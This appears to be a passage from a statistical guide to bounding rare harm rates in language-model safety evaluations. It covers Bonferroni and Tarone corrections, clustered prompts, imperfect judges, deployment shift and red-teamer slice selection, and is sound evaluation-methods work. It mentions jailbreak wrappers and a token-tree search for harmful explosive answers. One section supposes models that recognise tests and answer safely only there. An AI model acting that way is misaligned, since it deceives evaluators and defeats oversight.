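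The rule slightly overstates the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne, 2022) proposes 3/(n + 1.7), which is too low by less than 1% for any n above 3. For 100 prompts it gives 2.95%, the same as the exact formula to two decimal places.

For K slices with a Bonferroni correction, α/K replaces α, and the bound for a clean slice becomes

u = 1 − (α/K)^(1/n) ≈ ln(K/α)/n.

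With 78 slices the numerator is 7.35, so the rule of three becomes roughly a rule of seven. When a slice has harmful answers, testers solve the full binomial equation at level α/K. For the 12-by-5 evaluation this gives the following simultaneous upper bounds:

| Slice | Prompts | No harmful answers | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 100 | 7.1% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| One category | 500 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
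| One language | 1,200 | 0.61% | 0.81% | 0.98% |
| Everything | 6,000 | 0.12% | 0.16% | 0.20% |

When τ is 1%, a language slice can pass with two harmful answers, but a category slice fails even with none. No cell could pass even if τ were 5%.

The binomial formula assumes one harm rate throughout the slice, but a category combines five languages whose rates may differ. If a category has no harmful answers, the bound is still valid for its average rate. The chance of seeing no harmful answers is the product of each prompt's chance of a harmless answer, and for a given average this product is largest when all the chances are equal. Unequal rates therefore only make the bound more conservative. Hoeffding proved in 1956 that the same holds for a few harmful answers, provided the count is at least one below the number expected at the threshold.

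*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule of three has no simple version for counts above zero and that combining several of its bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. In the 12-by-5 evaluation, averaging 60 uncorrected bounds from cells with no harmful answers would give an overall bound of 2.95%, while applying the rule to 6,000 harmless answers gives 0.05%. A large slice's bound is therefore better calculated from the slice's own total, as in the table.

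### The number of prompts

Setting the bound equal to τ and solving for n gives the smallest sample with which a clean slice can earn a certificate:

n = ln(K/α)/(−ln(1 − τ)), rounded up.

| Threshold τ | 1 slice | 78 slices | 100 slices | 1,000 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 144 | 149 | 194 |
| 1% | 299 | 732 | 757 | 986 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,349 | 7,598 | 9,899 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 73,521 | 76,006 | 99,030 |

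These are prompts per slice, and they must be independent, so paraphrases of one request don't count separately.

The number of prompts each slice needs depends more on how low the harm threshold τ is than on how many slices are tested. Lowering the threshold tenfold requires ten times as many prompts, whereas testing ten times as many slices adds only ln(10)/τ prompts to each slice, or about 230 at τ = 1%. Going from one slice to 1,000 multiplies the requirement per slice by only 3.3. The total still grows with the number of slices if they don't share prompts. To certify all 60 cells at 1%, the testers would need at least 43,920 prompts instead of 6,000, and at 0.1% they would need 440,940.

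Testers need far fewer prompts if they give up the separate claims about cells. If they decide in advance to certify only the 12 categories, the five languages and the whole evaluation, K is 18, and a category with no harmful responses needs 586 prompts to pass at 1%. With 118 prompts per cell, the evaluation would have 7,080 prompts. That is 18% more than the original design, under which no category could pass at 1%.

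A sample that only just allows a certificate leaves no room for bad luck. With 78 slices and τ at 1%, the chance that a slice with a true harm rate of 0.1% passes depends on how many harmful answers the design allows:

| Harmful answers allowed | Prompts needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 732 | 48% |
| 1 | 969 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,171 | 89% |

The testers must use the same rule whatever they observe. If they require no harmful answers from 732 prompts and then see one, they can't add 237 more prompts and apply the second row.

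Formulas for comparing models don't give the number of prompts a slice needs when harms are rare. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculates how many shared prompts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models, with optional Bonferroni or Holm corrections. The number is proportional to the variance of the difference and inversely proportional to the square of the gap. For example, distinguishing 65% accuracy from 60% takes 1,028 prompts if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.3. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, whereas halving the threshold for a clean slice only doubles it.

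Kaur also finds that rarer harms require more prompts, by asking how much a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, should change someone's mind. Kaur compares a model with some harm rate to one with half that rate. A clean result is less likely at the higher rate, so it favours the lower one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is barely any evidence. To cut those odds by a factor of ten, testers need 458 harmless answers when the higher rate is 1% and about 4,600 when it is 0.1%. Kaur calculates that with at most 100,000 prompts, testers cannot even halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 0.0014%.

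Kaur suggests two ways around this limit. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers as harmful raises the measured harm rate, which can make a category feasible to test again. Attacks that succeed often against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones can provide far more evidence per attempt than ordinary prompts. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless answers at a rate of 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative, and testers would have to know the actual rates for both kinds of model. A failed attack also doesn't bound the harm rate on ordinary prompts, so it can't replace the sample sizes in the table.

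### Max-T in small samples

Arawjo also tested simultaneous methods for comparing systems. The table shows the results for pass/fail outcomes. The intervals cover every pairwise difference between systems, and the error rates refer to false claims of a difference.

| Number of items | 15 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All max-T bootstrap intervals correct (target: 95%) | 78.0% | 88.2% | 92.6% | 95.3% |
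| All Šidák intervals correct (target: 95%) | 99.5% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| Any false difference, Westfall–Young permutation (limit: 5%) | 1.8% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Any false difference, Romano–Wolf bootstrap (limit: 5%) | 3.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.2% |

In the worst setting, the max-T intervals were all correct at once in only 3.3% of repetitions. With Šidák's correction, which is almost identical to Bonferroni's, that share never fell below 92%. Arawjo therefore recommends Šidák intervals for fewer than 100 items.

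These simulations concern differences between systems, so the percentages don't transfer to upper bounds on a single harm rate. The cause of the failures still applies, because max-T was least reliable when one outcome was very rare. The 95.3% for 100 items averages over mostly moderate pass rates, so it doesn't show that max-T is reliable for a cell with 100 prompts and a harm rate of 1%.

The number of harmful answers is a more useful guide. For p-values, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method with 30 or more items, unless any system has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome. In that case, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which corrects exact or rank-based p-values and uses the logical links between pairwise comparisons. A 100-prompt cell with a 1% harm rate has only a 0.3% chance of producing at least five harmful answers. If the same limit applied to harm rates, max-T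 would be unsuitable for nearly every cell in the 12-by-5 evaluation.

### Getting more out of exact tests

Šidák's correction tests each of K slices at level 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K). It is valid for upper bounds on overlapping slices if the prompts are independent. A harmful answer can only raise the counts of the slices that contain it, so the bounds tend to hold at the same time. For 78 slices, however, the correction raises the level only from Bonferroni's 0.0641% to 0.0657%, so a slice needs just two or three fewer prompts than the 732 required under Bonferroni.

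Holm's method gains more when many slices pass. Once 70 of the 78 have passed, it tests the next at α/8, for which a clean slice needs 505 prompts at τ = 1%. The last remaining slice needs only 299. Like the step-down version of max-T, Holm's method produces a pass list but no extra upper bounds.

Accounting for the discreteness of the counts can give the largest gain. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2018) describes Tarone's 1990 correction, which uses the smallest p-value each test could produce. For a slice with n prompts, this is (1 − τ)ⁿ, the p-value when no harms are observed. A slice that can't pass even with no observed harms can't be falsely certified, so it needs no share of the allowed error.

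For each k from 1 upwards, Tarone's procedure counts the slices whose smallest possible p-value is at most α/k. It stops at K*, the first k for which this count is at most k, and tests every slice at α/K*.

With τ at 2% in the 12-by-5 evaluation, a clean cell has a p-value of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so no cell can pass. A clean category has a p-value of 0.004%, and larger slices can have even lower p-values. Eighteen slices can therefore pass, so K* is 18 and the level for each rises from 0.064% to 0.28%. A category can then pass with up to two harmful answers among 500 instead of one. If its true harm rate is 0.2%, its chance of a certificate rises from 74% to 92% with no extra prompts.

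The familywise guarantee still holds. If every slice were exactly at the 2% threshold, testers would issue a false certificate in at most 0.8% of evaluations with the ordinary Bonferroni correction, far below the permitted 5%, and in at most 4.6% with Tarone's correction. The testers must fix τ before they see the results, because the smallest possible p-values depend on τ.

Under Tarone's procedure, a slice can pass at a stricter familywise error rate and fail at a looser one, because raising α may bring more slices into the count and so increase K*. Zhu and Guo avoid this by using every p-value that a test can produce. They choose the largest cutoff for which the slices' probabilities of a p-value at or below it, each calculated at the threshold harm rate, add up to at most α. They prove that this controls the familywise error rate however the tests depend on each other, and that it rejects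 every hypothesis that Tarone's procedure rejects.

In Zhu and Guo's simulations of clinical trials, the advantage was largest in small samples. With ten outcomes and five patients per group, the familywise error rate was 0.20% with their method and 0.05% with Tarone's. With 125 patients, the rates were 0.95% and 0.70%. All four rates are far below 5%, so discrete tests can remain very strict even after the correction.

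Testers can also simulate the null hypothesis. They set the harm rate in every cell to τ, generate thousands of artificial evaluations, calculate the exact p-values for all slices in each, and record the smallest. The cutoff is the largest value for which at most 5% of the recorded minima are at or below it. Zhu and Guo trace this approach for discrete data to Westfall and Wolfinger. It accounts for the discreteness of the data and the overlap between slices, and it still works when the real data contain no harmful answers.

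As in the fraud example, a simulation with every cell at τ can misjudge the correlation between overlapping slices. The simulation would also add little in the 12-by-5 evaluation, because Tarone's correction can already use up to 4.6 of the available 5 percentage points without any assumption about the correlations.

### Pooling information between slices

A Bayesian model can use results from other slices to estimate the rate in a small one. In partial pooling, testers treat the harm rates of all slices as draws from a common distribution, which they estimate from the data. Each slice's estimate then moves towards the overall average, and the estimates for small slices move the most.

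Suppose the common distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, which has an average of 1% and carries as much weight as 100 prompts. After 100 harmless answers in a cell, the cell's harm rate has a 95% probability of being below 1.5% under this model. At the stricter Bonferroni level, the upper limit is 3.6%, about half the exact bound of 7.1%.

The gain depends on assuming that the cells are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known before the results arrive sets weapons apart from plagiarism. Under that assumption, the model is right on average across cells, but it can be badly wrong about an unusual one. A cell with a true rate of 4% still shows no harms 1.7% of the time, and its limit of 3.6% is then too low. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* similarly argues that, for fairness metrics, Bayesian models may estimate a subgroup's result more accurately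 but don't support the same statistical analysis as a confidence interval.

Testers who want a neutral prior still have to choose one, because different neutral priors give different limits. After 100 harmless answers, a uniform prior, which treats all harm rates as equally likely, gives a 95% upper limit of 2.9%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 1.9%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) cites such differences as a reason to put real knowledge into the prior, and argues that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. That is a good argument for partial pooling when a team is deciding where to test next. But a certificate for each slice must hold even for a slice unlike the others, so it requires the exact bound.

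### Searching for rare answers

Random sampling is a slow way to find an answer that a model gives once in a million attempts, so Nazeri and colleagues search for such answers directly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its possible answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, and an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its branch.

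The method assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. When the search reaches a harmful beginning, it can therefore add the probability of that whole branch to a running total and stop exploring that branch. The total is a lower bound on the prompt's harm rate, because any undiscovered harmful branches could only increase it. Unlike a confidence bound, this bound cannot be wrong because of sampling error.

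Nazeri and colleagues decide where to search by comparing the model's average internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. The search favours probable branches whose activations point in that direction. A poor direction makes the search less productive but can't make the lower bound false.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it contained certain words. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a temperature of 1.0, the search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful answer. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, and its exact interval ran from zero to 5.2%. In another experiment, the search found a rare token that consistently led to harmful answers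 when the model chose it. Nazeri and colleagues note that earlier methods for rare outputs, including importance sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, give estimates without a guaranteed bound.

These lower bounds can prove that harmful answers are possible, but a certificate needs an upper bound. They also apply only to single prompts, and Nazeri and colleagues leave the extension to distributions of prompts for future work.

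In principle, the same tree could also give an upper bound, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the complete answers found to be harmless. For long answers this bound would be close to 100%, because the harmless probability is spread over an enormous number of texts and any search covers only a tiny fraction of them.

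## What if prompts, answers and judgements are not independent?

The figure of 299 harmless answers for a 1% threshold assumes that every prompt is an independent draw, that the judge is always right, and that users will send the same kinds of prompt to the same model. Testers often break the first assumption deliberately, because new harmful requests take effort to write. They paraphrase an existing request, translate it, change its details and sample several answers to each version. All the answers that come from one request form a cluster, and 100 answers from one cluster are weaker evidence than 100 answers to separate requests.

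### Drawing whole clusters

The bootstrap should mimic how a repeat of the evaluation would differ from the original. If testers would write new requests and vary them as before, they should resample requests and keep everything derived from each one, including its paraphrases and the repeated answers to each paraphrase.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) resampled this way in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They took 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and replaced the dangerous words with slots. They translated and paraphrased these templates and filled the slots with harmful or harmless details, which produced 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. The prompts made from one request form a family. To compute confidence intervals, they resampled the 200 families with replacement 2,000 times, keeping each family together. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test for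 AI agents, does the same with 1,249 test rows from 152 source records. It also recomputes every denominator in each resample because the families differ in size.

Testers don't draw anything that would stay the same if they repeated the evaluation, such as the list of languages. The choice is less clear for other features, such as jailbreak wrappers, which are texts designed to get a model to comply. Neuwinger and colleagues also put harmful requests into ten of these wrappers. Drawing only requests shows how the rate would vary with new requests in the same ten wrappers. To make a claim about jailbreak wrappers in general, testers would have to draw wrappers too, and ten is a small sample. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) has a similar crossed design, in which 53 "runners" share many of the same cases. Its bootstrap draws runners and then cases within each runner, which corrects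 for the main source of dependence but not for the shared cases.

As before, each bootstrap draw must apply to every slice. A fraud request translated into five languages counts towards 12 of the 78 slices: five cells, five language totals, the fraud total and the grand total. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests models' defences against social engineering, applies the same draws of its 20 scenario families to all models and comparisons.

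For the cluster version of max-T, let G be the number of clusters. Cluster g contributes n_gk answers to slice k, of which x_gk are harmful, and nₖ is the slice's total number of answers. The observed rate is p̂ₖ = Σ x_gk / nₖ, and its standard error is

seₖ = √( G/(G − 1) × Σ (x_gk − p̂ₖ × n_gk)² ) / nₖ,

where both sums run over clusters. Two steps of the max-T procedure change:

1. Draw G clusters with replacement, each with all its answers and verdicts. If the design fixed the number of requests per category, draw that number within each category, and compute the standard errors by adding up the variances from each category.
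2. Recompute p̂*ₖ and se*ₖ for every slice from this one draw, counting a cluster drawn twice as two clusters.

The rest of the calculation stays the same. Each resample gives a largest value of (p̂ₖ − p̂*ₖ)/se*ₖ across the slices, c is the 95th percentile of these largest values, and the upper bound for each slice is p̂ₖ + c × seₖ.

The standard error now depends on where the harmful answers fall. Suppose the fraud category has 100 requests, each in five languages, and 5 of the 500 answers are harmful. If the harmful answers come from five different requests, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, about the same as for independent answers. If all five respond to translations of one request, it is 1.0 points. The standard error for the Swahili total doesn't change, because each request appears in it only once.

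### What a cluster is worth

The design effect summarises the loss of information. If clusters have m answers each and two answers from the same cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the observed rate is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent answers. Dividing the number of answers by this factor gives the effective sample size. Kaur shows how quickly it falls: with clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which leaves about 29% of the nominal sample.

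Developers' own tests have this structure. Anthropic checks the political even-handedness of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, or nine per topic. If scores within a topic had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,350 pairs would carry as much information as 750 independent ones.

In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, the model Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated HarmBench prompts, with a 95% interval from 12.2% to 15.2%. About 2,000 independent prompts would give an interval of that width. All the languages, paraphrases and fillings together therefore gave about as much precision as ten independent prompts per original request.

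The variants still helped find failures. In tests with a second set of requests, scoring only one filling per template would have missed about half of the templates that produced a harmful answer.

Their intervals also show that the bootstrap fails when a model gives no harmful answers, even if it resamples whole clusters. Olmo gave no harmful answers to the 200 original English requests, so its bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the exact one-sided upper bound is 1.5%.

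To combine the two corrections, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread matches ρ. Kaur describes putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula as a first-order heuristic. The design effect describes the variance of the observed rate, but the bound for a slice with no harmful answers depends on the probability of seeing none, which the variance doesn't determine.

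The table applies each approach to 500 harmless answers from 20 families of 25.

| How testers treat the 500 harmless answers | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| As 500 independent answers | 0.60% |
| Beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Effective sample of 147 | 2.0% |
| As 20 families, each counted once | 13.9% |

The effective sample size gives a cautious bound here. With a correlation of 0.1, the bound can range from about 0.7% to 1.7%, depending on how harm rates vary between families. But all these figures assume that testers know ρ, which they can't estimate from a slice with no harmful answers. An estimate from other slices would help only if harmful answers cluster the same way there.

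The last row of the table does not require a value for ρ. A family fails if any of its answers is harmful. Its share of harmful answers is zero unless it fails, and at most 100% if it does, so the average share is at most the proportion of families that fail. An exact upper bound on that proportion is therefore also a valid upper bound on the harm rate, provided the families are independent draws and count equally. The drawback is that certifying a 1% threshold in a single slice this way takes 299 families with no harmful answers, however many answers each family contains.

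The bootstrap also fails when few clusters contain harmful answers. If a slice's harmful answers all come from one of 20 families, 36% of resamples miss that family. The max-T statistic is infinite in those resamples, so there is no usable critical value. If the harmful answers come from two families, 12% of resamples miss both.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a pilot study of whether models behave differently in evaluations, had this problem with 20 items and 84 answers per item. One effect on harmful answers had a p-value of 2.5% by the standard formula and 18% by the cluster bootstrap. A few resamples contained almost no variation in harmful compliance, which made their standard errors unstable. The researchers kept 2.5% as their main result because the estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples. That is a reasonable argument about the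 effect's direction, but a certificate depends on the size of the error, and 20 items are too few to determine that size reliably.

### Two rates in the Claude 2 model card

Repeated answers to one prompt are the simplest kind of cluster. The Claude 2 evaluation that Kaur cites had five answers to each of 328 prompts and 4 flagged prompts, so "harm rate" could refer to at least two different rates.

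Four of the 328 prompts were flagged, a rate of 1.2% per prompt, and Kaur gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing 4 by all 1,640 answers gives 0.24%, which is the correct rate per answer only if each flagged prompt had exactly one harmful answer. Kaur reports that, according to the card, about half of the sampled answers were affected in one flagged case, which suggests two or three of the five. If a prompt was flagged whenever at least one answer was harmful, the other three flagged prompts had between 3 and 15 harmful answers in total, so the rate per answer is between 0.30% and 1.1%.

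Under that reading, the same argument as for families gives a one-sided 95% bound of 2.8% on both rates. Treating the 1,640 answers as independent would give a much smaller bound, but the case in which half the answers were affected is evidence that they are not independent.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Everything so far concerns sampling error. A judge who misses harmful answers causes a bias, which no familywise correction removes. If the judge catches a share d of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a slice with harm rate p has the judged rate

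r = d × p + f × (1 − p).

Max-T and exact tests control errors about r, while the certificate is about p.

Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and raises no false alarms. Certifying that p is below 1% then means showing that r is below 0.8%. This takes 373 prompts with no flagged answers, compared with 299 for a perfect judge. With a Bonferroni correction for 78 slices, the numbers are 916 and 732.

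Ignoring the judge's errors gets more dangerous as the sample grows. If the true rate is exactly 1% and testers treat this judge as perfect, a test that requires 299 unflagged answers issues a false certificate 9% of the time instead of 5%. With 10,000 prompts, where the exact test allows up to 83 flagged answers, the chance of a false certificate rises to about 66%, because the judged rate is below 1% and a larger sample estimates it more precisely.

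False alarms have the opposite effect. A judge who wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers makes it almost impossible to certify even a perfectly safe model at 1%. Testers can subtract the false alarms from the judged rate, but they need to know the false-alarm rate f very accurately.

High agreement with humans doesn't rule out such a bias. At a harm rate of 1%, the judge that misses a fifth of harmful answers agrees with a perfect human 99.8% of the time. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is 0.89, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on raw judge scores just because agreement is high. For many agreement measures on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest at almost perfect agreement. With yes/no scores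 and Cohen's κ, the risk fell but did not disappear.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which treats the judge's scores as predictions that are easy to collect but biased. Humans label a random sample of the answers that the judge has scored. Testers subtract the judge's score from the human score for each answer in that sample, then add the average difference to the judge's average over all answers. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both averages.

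Suppose the judge flags 1.0% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 1,000, humans find 13 harmful answers and the judge flags only 10 of them. The corrected rate is 1.3%, with a standard error of about 0.20 percentage points. The human labels alone would give the same rate with a standard error of 0.36 points, so including the judge's scores makes the estimate more precise, and the correction removes their bias.

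When prompts are clustered, testers should resample each request together with its answers, judge scores and human labels. They can then run max-T on the corrected rates only if the sample is large. Arawjo's software does not correct a judge with fewer than 15 human labels, but that minimum is far too low for rare harms. If 1% of answers are harmful and the judge misses 20% of those, 0.2% of all answers are harmful answers that the judge misses. A random sample of 100 labels contains no misses 82% of the time. The estimated correction is then zero, and the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about it.

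Testers could instead measure d on answers known to be harmful, perhaps from a model without safeguards. If the judge catches 80 of 100 such answers, the exact lower bound on d at the 2.5% error level is 71%. If the other 2.5% is used for the harm rate, a single slice needs 520 unflagged answers. This method needs far fewer labels, but it assumes that the judge catches the tested model's harmful answers at least as often as it catches the known ones. That assumption could be wrong, because subtle failures by a well-guarded model may be harder to spot.

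Testers also need to check d in each slice. If a judge catches 80% of harmful answers on average but only 50% in Swahili, a Swahili slice needs 598 unflagged answers to pass. If testers used the average instead, they would require only 373, and a Swahili slice with a true harm rate of 1% would pass 15% of the time.

Neuwinger and colleagues found signs of such differences when they compared their main judge with two others. Cohen's κ between the main judge and Llama Guard 4 fell from 0.53 in English to 0.31 in the languages with the least training data. With Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 0.59 to 0.42. κ also depends on how common harmful answers are, so these figures don't give d directly, but they are a good reason to measure d for each language.

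Their comparison also shows how much the meaning of a threshold depends on what the judge counts as harmful. Llama 3.3 70B marked as harmful only 523 of the 1,134 answers that the main judge had flagged, largely because the main judge also counted partial compliance and information with both harmless and harmful uses. Most of their conclusions about which model or language was safer still held when the judge changed, but a certificate for a 1% threshold might not, because it depends on the harm rate itself and not just on how rates compare.

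### From test prompts to deployment

Even with a perfect judge and independent prompts, a certificate would cover only the distribution that the prompts came from. *Beyond Detection* warns that its intervals describe variation across constructed scenarios and are not guarantees for deployment. Kaur gives the general reason, which is that a model might answer harmfully only to one kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test but makes up most of what users send. A test without harmful answers therefore puts no limit on the deployed harm rate unless testers assume some link between the test and deployment distributions.

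The simplest way to relate the test harm rate to the deployed one is to assume a cap on how much the two prompt distributions differ. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployed harm rate is at most ten times the test rate. Certifying a rate of at most 1% in deployment then requires certifying at most 0.1% in the test, which takes 2,995 harmless answers for a single slice.

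Benchmark prompts may differ greatly from real ones. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is unsurprising, since most users don't ask for anything harmful. Kaur notes that the benchmarks could still resemble real attackers' prompts, but no large public collection of those prompts exists to check this.

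Cherian and Candès extend their audit from slices to a declared class of distribution shifts. Each shift is a function h that gives every prompt x a weight of zero or more. The harm rate under the shift is

p(h) = E[L × h(x)] / E[h(x)],

where L is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A slice is the special case in which h is 1 inside the slice and 0 outside. For a finite list of shifts, their bootstrap works as it does for slices. It also covers some infinite classes, such as all bounded weights that only rise or only fall with one feature of the prompt, for instance its length.

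Simultaneous bounds on slices also apply to any mixture of those slices. In the 12-by-5 evaluation, a language with no harmful answers has an upper bound of 0.61% on its harm rate. If all five languages have that result, the same bound holds for every mixture of the five, with no further correction. Testers can therefore apply the bounds to next year's traffic even if the mix of languages changes, as long as the kinds of prompts within each language stay the same.

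For smoother changes, Cherian and Candès use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. It defines an infinite class of weight functions that change gradually between similar inputs. The bootstrap then needs only one matrix calculation per resample, and its 95th percentile t* gives the upper bound

p̂(h) + t*/h̄²,

where h̄ is the average weight over the test prompts. Their Theorem 5.1 states that these bounds hold for every h in the class at once with probability at least 1 − α as the sample grows. The kernel must be bounded, continuous and positive definite, which the common Gaussian kernel is, and the loss must be bounded and vary. Testers fix the kernel in advance but can choose h after seeing the data. In one simulation with 1,000 records, Cherian and Candès audited prediction ranges designed to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. For a shift towards three separate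 regions of the input, they could guarantee at least 84.0%.

The h̄² in the bound causes the same problem as the q² in Algorithm 1. A shift that concentrates on a small part of the data has a low average weight, and halving that average quadruples the margin. Rescaling would help, but Cherian and Candès found that it took too much computation. Rare harms are also a problem here, because t* is zero if the test has no harmful answers. No weight function can add a kind of prompt that the test lacks.

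Testers also have to know which h describes their deployment. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong tried to estimate such weights with a logistic regression that told old inputs from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the two sets perfectly, which pushed every weight to its minimum, so the reweighting stopped working without any error message. Compressing the inputs to 32 dimensions helped on one type of shift, but the method had no guarantee.

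### Updated models and recognised tests

Reweighting prompts assumes that each prompt is as likely to get a harmful answer in deployment as in the test. Updating the model or its safeguards can change that likelihood. The measured rate depends on both, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, and some test settings can't occur in deployment. A certificate therefore applies to only one version of the model and its safeguards.

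Monitoring can reveal some changes after release. Leong compared a safety classifier's recent scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. In 86.8% of runs on simulated streams of prompts, the monitor raised an alarm after a shift and raised none in a matching stream without a shift. The average delay was about 40 prompts. An alarm means that the scores have changed, but the harm rate may not have. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the monitor.

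Models that behave differently when they recognise a test are harder to deal with. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts and never answers those harmfully, but answers the rest harmfully 5% of the time, as it does all prompts in deployment. Its harm rate in the test is then 0.5%, and a large enough evaluation will certify it at 1%. A judge who catches only 10% of harmful answers would lower the measured rate by the same factor, but human labels could reveal the judge's misses. They can't reveal this gap, because the model's answers to the prompts it recognises really are harmless.

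Kaur considers the extreme case, in which the model infers that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation. All the answers then depend on that one inference, so the entire evaluation is one cluster, like a set of paraphrases. In that case, 10,000 harmless answers may show little more than that the model recognised the test.

Testers can look for this by sending the same request with and without signs of an evaluation, as *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* does. A difference between the two versions is evidence that the test rate understates the deployed rate. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it does not, because a model that classifies both versions as tests would also respond to both in the same way.

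## What fails when red-teamers choose the slices?

The bounds described so far assume that testers fix the slices, prompts and sample sizes before the model answers anything. Red-teamers usually read the answers first, follow up on whatever looks promising, and name a problem once they have seen it. Whether this invalidates a certificate depends on what they choose and when they choose it.

### Choosing from the declared collection

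Suppose testers declare 78 slices and calculate simultaneous upper bounds for all of them. A red-teamer reads the results and quotes only the bound for fraud prompts in Swahili. That bound needs no further correction, because all 78 bounds hold together with probability at least 95%, and whenever they all hold, the quoted one does too.

Auerbach, Auerbach and McKenzie (2026), in *Post-selection inference for network structure*, apply this argument to groups of people or firms that researchers pick after looking at a drawing of a network. They note that it still works when the choice depends on outside information, such as the news story. *Valid post-selection inference* (2013) calls the wider bounds "simultaneity insurance" and notes that they also cover informal choices that can't be written down as a rule.

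In their audit of prediction ranges, Cherian and Candès used 4,000 records and looked for the worst interval of each length after seeing the data. They could still say with 95% confidence that no interval of length 1 had coverage below 80.2%.

Only simultaneous coverage protects against every way of choosing slices. If an opponent knows the true harm rates and quotes a failed bound whenever there is one, the quoted bound is correct only when all 78 are. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves for regression models that protection against every selection rule is equivalent to simultaneous coverage. A weaker guarantee can sometimes be enough if testers commit to a particular rule, as with the uncorrected bound on the worst slice.

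### One clean slice in a thousand

The coverage guarantee no longer holds if testers search many slices and correct for only the one they report. Suppose a model has a true harm rate of 3.5% in each of 1,000 independent slices, and testers send 100 prompts to each. A slice shows no harmful answers with probability 0.965¹⁰⁰, or 2.8%, so this happens in about 28 slices. The uncorrected 95% upper bound for each of them is 2.95%, which is below the true rate.

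A report might present only one of these slices, with no harmful answers to 100 prompts, and state with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below 3%. That bound is correct for a slice chosen in advance, but a reader couldn't tell from the report that there were 999 others. Correcting for all 1,000 slices gives a valid but much weaker bound of 9.4%.

Picking the slice that looks worst causes the opposite error, overstating the harm rate. In the same evaluation, the worst-looking slice usually has 10 or 11 harmful answers, about three times the expected number. With 11, the uncorrected 95% lower bound is 6.3%, although the slice's true harm rate is 3.5%, the same as every other slice's.

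| Slice reported | Harmful answers | Uncorrected 95% bound | Corrected for 1,000 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the cleanest | 0 of 100 | at most 2.95% (false) | at most 9.4% |
| The worst | 11 of 100 | at least 6.3% (false) | at least 2.5% |

Economists call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It also affects rankings of language models, where the top score reflects both the model's quality and luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulates 3,000 benchmark samples to compare the winner's raw score with an adjusted one, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines the same bias in benchmarks that developers use adaptively.

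An exaggerated failure rate, like a false flag, does less damage than a false certificate, because further testing will probably correct it. The harmful answers are still real, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming as an "existence proof" even when it measures nothing. If a red-teamer finds that the model complies with four out of five requests written as recipes, the developer has learned about a failure. But the slice "requests written as recipes" was not in the collection, so none of the 78 bounds applies to it, and the observed 80% is probably too high.

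### Defining a slice from the data

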